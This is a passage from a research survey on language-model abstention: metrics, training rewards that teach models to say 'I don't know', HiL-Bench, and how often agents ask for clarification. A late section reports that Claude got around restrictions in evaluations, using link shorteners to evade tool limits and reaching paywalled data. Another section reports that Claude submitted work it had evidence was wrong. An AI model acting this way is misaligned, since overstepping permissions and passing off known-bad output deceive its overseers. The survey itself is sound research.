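A higher net score does not always mean better abstention. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so we can calculate the percentage wrong from the net score and the accuracy. On the original questions, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's net score was roughly nine times as high, but its hallucination rate was about 73%, compared with 48% for the older model. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on a smaller share of those questions.

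Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on version 1.1 with fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but far fewer wrong ones. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

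These results also limit how far we can generalise from AbstentionBench. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 17%, so reasoning and frequent abstention can go together. But AA-Omniscience tests whether a model knows a fact, and a model could do well on it and still make up a detail the question left out, such as the dog's weight.

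### What the Intelligence Index rewards

Developers and buyers often look at an overall ranking before any single test. One such ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines nine tests into a score out of 100. Version 5.0.1 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, measured as 1 minus the hallucination rate. According to VentureBeat, each had a weight of 6.25% when the company added AA-Omniscience to the index in version 4.0, so abstention now counts for less of the score.

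The index uses the hallucination rate instead of the net score, which has some odd effects. The table shows how many index points a model would earn from 100 questions.

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Points for accuracy | Points for avoiding hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| 81 | 9 | 10 | 72 | 47% | 8.1 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
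| 10 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The second row shows the first model after it withholds one answer in ten at random. It loses nine right answers to avoid one wrong one, and its net score falls, but its index total rises by 1.7 points. The same calculation shows that any model that answers everything and makes some mistakes can raise its total by withholding a few answers at random. For this model, the total is highest when it withholds about 15% of its answers, and falls if it withholds more.

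The 5% weight is large enough to matter for real models. By the same estimates, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 points from this part of the index and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, even though Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis publishes the net score separately, so readers can see when the two measures give conflicting results.

The other 85% of the index rewards abstention much less. Most of it comes from agent tasks. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Models are prompted for their confidence in each answer, but the index scores only correctness, so a wrong answer there scores the same as an abstention.

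### Whether the metric changed the models

When Artificial Analysis announced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it argued, as Kalai and colleagues do, that hallucination persists because grading doesn't penalise wrong answers. The company released the 600 public questions to help developers build more reliable models. Google's results are what we would expect if developers responded. Around the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led on net score with a hallucination rate of 88%. On version 1.1 of the test, two Gemini 4 models had rates of 4% and 11%. The change of questions is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Memorisation of the public questions is also unlikely to explain it, because 86 models scored almost the same on version 1.1's public and private questions.

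A fall in hallucination rates after the metric appeared doesn't prove that the metric caused it. Three Claude models had the lowest rates at launch, before any developer could have responded to the ranking. OpenAI had already published abstention rates for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. Developers have other reasons to reduce false answers, including customer complaints and the risk of lawsuits.

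The best result on a leaderboard also tends to improve as more models enter. The launch compared 36 models and version 1.1 started with 86, so the lowest hallucination rate could fall even if the typical model abstained no better than before. Training the same model with and without a reward for abstaining would give much better evidence of what the reward does.

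## Experiments that put abstention into the training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing just as accuracy scores do. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that this kind of training could cut a model's refusals to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%. A three-valued reward instead scores "I don't know" below a right answer but above a wrong one.

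Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once with the ordinary reward and once with a three-valued reward. They tested it on trivia questions, using a score on which always abstaining earns 0. The model averaged −0.133 per question with the ordinary reward and 0.034 with the three-valued reward. The three-valued reward clearly improved the score, but the result was only slightly better than never answering.

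### How the middle value sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns w and "I don't know" earns a. By the same reasoning as for test scores, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving when

p > (a − w)/(1 − w).

If a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold equals the abstention reward, a. If it earns −1 and abstaining earns 0.3, the threshold is 1.3/2, or 65%.

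In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while training two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used about 8,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Wrong answers earned −1. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

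| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At a threshold of 25%, where even a blind guess among four options breaks even, neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but Granite abstained far too much. At a reward of 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. At a reward of 0.3, it answered none, although answers that accurate would still have been worth giving at the corresponding threshold of 65%.

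Before training, when Qwen had no option to abstain, it answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% incorrectly. At the highest reward, it answered 48.0% correctly and 10.3% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have left about 40% right and 19% wrong, so the model skipped questions selectively, but it lost almost as many right answers as wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

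The same method failed on mathematics problems without listed options, where Granite never abstained even after training. It had almost never said "I don't know" on these problems before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, about half the untrained model's error rate.

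That result is less impressive when compared with the version that never abstained, which got 66% right and 34% wrong. Teaching abstention first reduced right answers by 31 per 100 problems and wrong answers by only 8, so the error rate among the answers given rose from 34% to 43%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes two ways that training can lower selective risk at a given coverage, by improving the answers or by withholding a larger share of the wrong ones. In this experiment, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from better answers, and teaching abstention first undid much of that benefit.

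### Collapse into answering nothing, or everything

Granite's behaviour fits a theory from *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A model can collapse into abstention when its average chance of being right on the training questions is below the threshold, because answering everything then earns less than answering nothing. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions, below the 50% and 65% thresholds at which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen was right on 67.5%, above all four thresholds.

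Training a model to abstain on hard questions also pushes it to abstain on easy ones it could answer, because training changes parameters that affect many questions at once. Once the model rarely answers, its sampled responses include too few correct answers for training to reinforce answering. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this may not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that the effect of the common form of this penalty on training weakens at the same rate as the effect of the reward. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from below zero to zero, so it can appear to be improving.

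They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen to meet the condition. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the facts. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed by step 10, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

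*KARL* (2026) describes a similar early collapse and gives a further reason for it. For many questions, every sampled response is either wrong or an abstention, so any reward that ranks abstaining even slightly above a wrong answer favours abstaining.

The training algorithm can also change the penalty's effect. The widely used GRPO algorithm takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for that question and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong response scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. If that response were right, it would score +2.65. When answers are rare, training therefore moves the model toward a confidence threshold of 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 to set it at 90%.

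The opposite failure, answering everything, has a simpler cause. Terven and colleagues point out that if every sampled response is an answer, a larger penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally. Subtracting the average reward cancels the penalty, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain. Both failures come from a lack of variety in the sampled responses, which explains why a small change in the middle value can move a model from one failure to the other.

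### Rewarding confidence instead

One way to avoid collapse is to make the model answer every question during training and state how confident it is. A developer can choose a confidence threshold afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward of this kind, called RLCR. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the expected deduction is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model earns a higher expected reward by stating the true probability.

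The credit for a correct answer has to be large enough to keep the model from giving wrong answers deliberately. If the model has probability p of being right and reports that confidence honestly, the expected deduction is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model is certain to be wrong. A model trained only to minimise this deduction could improve its score on a hard question by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Che and colleagues show that with a credit above 1, greater accuracy always raises the expected reward. With a credit of 2, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% instead of collapsing. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so the result may not carry over to confidence stated in words.

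Models that state their confidence tend to use only a few values, and give the same ones to right and wrong answers even after calibration training, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model learns only from the values it happens to produce during training. If it always says "95%", it gets no signal that "60%" would have earned a higher reward.

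RLCR rewards calibration, but calibration does not guarantee that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the reward on AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Its method, RLSR, takes 32 responses to each of 48 questions and ranks all 1,536 by stated confidence. The reward for each response is the weight that AURC gives to its rank, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one.

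They trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, or on BigMath, a set of math problems. The table gives AURC (lower is better) on tasks similar to the training tasks and on unfamiliar ones.

| Training reward | HotPotQA: familiar | HotPotQA: unfamiliar | BigMath: familiar | BigMath: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
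| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and calibration (RLCR) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Risk–coverage (RLSR) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

RLSR had the lowest AURC in every column and also did best with Llama-3.1-8B. The gain came mostly from better ranking of right answers above wrong ones by confidence. Luo and colleagues compared HotPotQA questions that all three trained models got right with those that all three got wrong. RLCR's average confidence was 45% on the right answers and 39% on the wrong ones, while RLSR's was 89% and 52%. However, RLCR was much better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.05 compared with 0.24 for RLSR.

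A lower AURC did not make the model useful at a strict error limit. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Luo and colleagues set each model's threshold to reach 75% accuracy. RLSR answered 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%), while RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). These samples are too small to show that one method controls errors better. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets performance at a given error limit more directly. It sets several acceptable error rates, finds the confidence thresholds that allow the most coverage at each, and rewards the model's confidence relative to those thresholds.

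### Stating the stakes in the prompt

With GracefulRL, described by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, the model itself decides whether to abstain, but training uses a different objective to prevent collapse. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining c. Instead of maximising the average reward, training maximises

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log P(not wrong).

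Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 50% to 100%. The objective therefore still strongly rewards a model that always abstains for starting to answer.

This objective does not quite reproduce the threshold rule. Suppose c = 0.8 and the model has at best a 10% chance of solving a problem. Under the threshold rule, it should always abstain. Under the logarithmic objective, the best policy is to attempt the problem with probability (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22% of the time. If its chance of success is 80% or more, it should always try.

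Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using five values of c from 0 to 0.8. Each prompt described the stakes in words, from instructions to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer at c = 0 to instructions to be careful and avoid guessing at c = 0.8. The prompt could therefore change how readily a single trained model answered. At c = 0.4, an ordinary training method made the smaller model abstain on every training problem, while with GracefulRL it answered 21% correctly and abstained on 58%.

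On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious prompt cut the 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while its right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Under that prompt, the model must have been right on less than 18% of the problems, so at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. With 0.8 points for each abstention, it would have earned at most 76 points per 100 problems, compared with 80 for never answering. It was still not cautious enough for the stated stakes, but almost anyone who has to check the answers would be far better off with it than with the guessing version.

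At the same error rate, GracefulRL also gave more correct answers than RLCR with a confidence threshold. That comparison doesn't settle whether abstention should be part of training or added afterwards, because RLCR rewards correctness less than Che and colleagues recommend.

Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. The model received partial credit when it neither hit a mine nor finished the board. With a credit of 0.5, it finished 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without the credit. They suggest that cautious play led to positions that were easier to finish. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

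### Abandoning a solution midway

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate after every token the chance that the final answer will be right, and the model stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. If that reward is 0.3, for example, the model stops when the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.2. This saves computing time compared with deciding after the reasoning is finished, and it can catch a solution going wrong, which a model can't foresee from the question alone.

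They left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to make the estimate from the model's internal state. They trained it on complete solutions labelled right or wrong, and gave each partial version of a solution the same label as the whole. They also proved that if the estimates are exact, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing or always abstaining.

The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose a solution has a 25% chance of success, but the next step will show whether it works. Abstaining now earns 0.3. Taking one more step and then abstaining if the solution fails earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.48. The rule doesn't account for the value of waiting, and it is guaranteed to be optimal only if the underlying model already solves problems as well as any model could.

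With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, the rule did better than methods that decided at a fixed point. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right without abstention. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At that abstention rate, the rule saved more than 90% as much computation as deciding before any reasoning. The estimator also worked well when trained on school mathematics and tested on competition problems, and almost as well the other way round.

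### "Too hard for me" and "has no answer"

Three-valued rewards give the same credit for abstaining whether a question is too hard for the model or has no answer. A user needs to know which it is, since only a hard question is worth passing to an expert. The difference also affects which training data to use. Shi and colleagues found that replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable mathematics problems largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones.

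*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions, then tested them on AbstentionBench. All the training questions had answers, but the models did not know many of them. The method builds on TruthRL (2025), which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. TIAR also adjusts the training signal for abstaining according to how hard the question is for the model. It strengthens the signal by about 0.33 if a third of the model's attempts at a question are right, and weakens it if most are right.

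The adjustment had little effect. For Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% and 72.7%). In the paper's main comparison, TIAR was best or tied for best in two of six categories for Llama and three of six for Qwen, although the abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 scores in five of six. Each result comes from a single training run.

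Models seem to have some of the information needed to recognise unanswerable questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest tendency to answer with the strongest tendency to abstain in ten models, just before they wrote the first word of a response. The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the tendency to answer was still stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the parts of the model involved in this choice was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference and made far fewer unnecessary abstentions.

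That classifier learned from examples labelled answerable or unanswerable. A reward that treats all abstentions alike provides no such labels, so even a model that abstains at the right times may be unable to tell the user why. Researchers could test whether training can teach the difference by giving separate credit for "this question lacks a detail" and "I could not solve this".

### What transfers

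There is some evidence that abstention training on mathematics transfers to factual questions. After training on mathematics, RLSR lowered AURC on unfamiliar tasks, which included factual questions, from 0.49 to 0.45, while training for correctness alone raised it to 0.53. Arora and colleagues' mathematics model also abstained more on AbstentionBench when the prompt asked for caution, and its average F1 score rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.59. But a model that always abstains scores 0.67 when half the questions are unanswerable, so the average alone does not show how much of the rise came from good judgement rather than general caution.

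Abstention trained on one set of factual questions can fail even on another set of factual questions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers, and released only those that passed a confidence threshold. On TriviaQA, the training dataset, this system answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, while a simpler filter answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. On NQ-Open, which also contains short factual questions, 43.0% of the released answers were wrong, and the system scored slightly below zero, the score for always abstaining. The automatic grader had rejected some valid answers, but correcting the mistakes the researchers found did not bring the score above zero.

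The same experiments tested penalties that the model had not seen. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in a control model that saw the same prompts but always trained with a 75% threshold, so the small response may have come from the wording of the prompt rather than from learning what the threshold meant. Each run trained on only 504 questions, and results varied between the three runs, so a longer experiment could find a real effect. GracefulRL responded much more strongly to its prompts, but Arora and colleagues tested it on the same five descriptions used in training.

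The largest model trained in these experiments was Qwen3-14B, which is not a frontier model. Pan and colleagues compared their trained Llama model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and the Llama model had the highest F1 score on questions with unknown answers, at 95.8. This suggests that a small model can learn to recognise such questions, but it doesn't show what the same training would do to a large one.

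A more capable model should be less prone to collapse because it answers more of its training questions correctly. Che and colleagues noted that most frontier models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience at its launch, and argued that training on such questions with its one-point penalty could start them drifting towards abstention. The leading models now score well above zero, but a higher penalty could restore the risk. Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 on the October 2026 version would fall to about −130 at a penalty of 9. A developer training a very cautious model would therefore need to choose easier questions or use a method designed to prevent collapse.

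## Agents that can stop and ask a person

An agent often discovers what information it lacks only after it has started a task, whereas a model answering a single question has all its information before it decides whether to answer. In the earlier example, a company told a coding agent to delete old customer records. Even if the company specified "older than five years", the agent might open the database and find three dates for each customer: when they signed up, last bought something and last logged in. Abstaining at that point would leave the task undone, but if the agent asks which date counts, a short reply lets it finish.

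If an agent guesses instead of asking a person, every later step depends on the guess. An agent that makes four independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, gets all four right only 41% of the time. But asking takes up a person's time. If a reply takes 5 minutes and a wrong guess takes 3 hours to fix, asking is better unless the guess is at least 97% likely to be right. If a wrong guess takes only 6 minutes to fix, asking is better only when the guess is less than 17% likely to be right. An agent that is 50% sure should therefore ask in the first case and guess in the second.

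### How HiL-Bench works

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI test of whether agents know when to stop and ask a person. It has 150 coding tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks adapted from BIRD, in which the agent turns an English question into a database query. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

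Necessary information is missing in 42% of the gaps. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

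Each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, have one definite answer, and be impossible to guess or look up. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the missing information.

Most gaps appear only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

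A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the human who answers questions. It compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, or if the question is too broad, it replies "irrelevant question". If a question covers several gaps, it answers for only one. Measured against human judgements, it wrongly rejected about one in eleven valid questions.

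### Scoring the questions

Precision here is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, the same formula as the F1 score in AbstentionBench.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is (2 × 0.08 × 0.80)/0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

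If each well-aimed question resolves a different gap, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2 × gaps resolved / (questions asked + number of gaps).

Another question therefore raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new gap is more than half the current score. An agent with a score of 60% should ask only if that chance is above 30%, while the agent with a score of 14.5% should ask if it is above about 7%. The metric penalises asking too many questions, but each additional useless question lowers the score by less as the number of questions grows.

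### Results for the first models

The table gives the results in percent. Each agent had three attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
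| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 54.3 | 22.7 | 32.1 |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 29.9 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 33.2 |

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% with full information to 39.3% when it had to ask, and GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents fill gaps in coding tasks with standard solutions because they have learned so many common practices, whereas an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognise as missing information.

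Solving a task requires resolving every gap in it, so an agent with moderate recall solves few tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Limited coding ability explains some of the failures, since three of the four models solved fewer than 70% of the coding tasks even with full information, but it cannot explain drops of 60 to 79 points.

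### How the models failed

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. They tended to make a wrong assumption early and act on it. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them addressed a gap.

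Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a problem and submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures on database tasks where it could have asked for help but instead pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong. The sample is small, and another language model classified the failures, but the result fits AbstentionBench's earlier finding that models express doubts in their reasoning and then leave them out of the answer.

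### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a reward based on Ask-F1. Each question earned 0.3 if it targeted a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated one already resolved. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of gaps it had found, so finding one of four gaps added 0.25. On such a task, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new gap:

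(0.3 + 0.25)p > 0.1(1 − p), so p > 0.1/0.65.

After training, precision and recall both improved on held-out tasks, and the model solved more of them. The reward did not depend on solving the task, so the higher pass rate came from training the model to ask better questions. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, and the reverse also held.

The results only partly support Trinh and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. Each domain had only 30 held-out tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points. Every training task also contained at least three gaps, so the model could have learned to always ask a few specific questions, and that habit would also transfer between domains. Adding tasks with no gaps would test whether the trained model can tell when it doesn't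 need help.

### Later models

Scores have risen quickly since the first tests. In an updated table from Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks, the most of any model in the paper. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. These scores appear to be pass rates on the same 300 tasks.

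Some of the increase may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. A higher pass rate alone doesn't show whether newer models ask better-targeted questions or just more of them. Developers can also practise on the 200 public tasks.

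Neither strong coding ability nor good abstention on factual questions guarantees a high score on HiL-Bench. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, according to Scale Labs, but only 57.0% in HiL-Bench. This comparison is rough because the results come from different agent software and half of the HiL-Bench tasks involve databases. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score on the factual questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1, ranks 22nd on HiL-Bench with 50.3%.

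### What the benchmark leaves out

The simulated human is a fixed language model that replies immediately and always has the answer. A real colleague may be in a meeting, misremember the requirement or say that either option is fine. Using a fixed model makes the test cheap and repeatable, but the test can't measure how an agent handles a slow or mistaken reply.

HiL-Bench makes the judgement easier by requiring every gap to be unguessable. In the customer records example, the agent had to weigh its chance of guessing right against the harm a mistake would do. In HiL-Bench, a guess at a planted gap almost always fails and the mistake always ruins the task, so the agent should always ask. The benchmark excludes gaps with a sensible default, such as retrying a failed connection three times, and an agent that asks about such a default loses precision. The agent never faces a gap where a guess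 is 70% likely to be right and a wrong guess is easy to correct.

Ask-F1 also accounts for the person's time only through precision. A yes-or-no question counts the same as one that takes an hour to investigate. And since each message gets at most one answer, an agent scores better by interrupting four times than by sending four questions in one message, even though many people would prefer the single message. A benchmark could instead deduct points for the estimated burden of each interruption and each minute spent replying, much as learning to defer penalizes consulting an expert.

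### Benchmarks that leave no room to ask

Most agent benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result. Some give incomplete or messy information but don't let the agent ask about it. One of these, AA-Briefcase, makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three times the weight the index gives to avoiding hallucination. Its 91 tasks come from simulated business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and board papers.

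According to the prompt, the agent cannot interact with the user and should list any assumptions in its final summary. The agent can use a give-up tool only if it concludes that the task is impossible because required files are missing or the request makes no sense.

An agent that is unsure which of two sales figures a manager wants therefore has to pick one. Recording the assumption lets the manager check it later, and suits work left running overnight. But this test gives no credit for being able to ask a good question, so developers who optimise for it have no reason to improve that skill.

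AutomationBench-AA, which has a 5% weight in the same index, does reward restraint. An agent gets zero for a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. This gives the agent a reason to avoid harmful actions, but not to ask someone whether an action is allowed.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks something,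 or when the user interrupts it.

Claude also classified the reasons for the stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

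These figures show that a deployed agent asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder, but they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often Claude asks. The reasons users interrupt suggest that Claude also sometimes fails to ask when it should. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, some of which Claude could have obtained by asking. The interruption data also leave out wrong guesses that users didn't notice.

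New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. When nobody approves each step, the agent's own decision to stop matters more, because the user may not notice a bad assumption until much later.

### Working around a restriction

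Agents can also lack permission, which a person has to grant. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude took actions its developers had not intended on real websites and systems. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool.

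In most of these cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and thought that clearer instructions about what was allowed might have prevented some of the cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations rather than rely on better instructions alone.

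The October report collects failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often Claude meets a restriction and stops. In the Claude Code data, Claude often stops to request access or approval. But the report identifies a weakness that HiL-Bench would miss. An agent that doesn't ask almost always fails a HiL-Bench task, whereas an agent that gets around a paywall may complete its task and get full marks unless the grader also checks how it got the data.

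### Asking a stronger model

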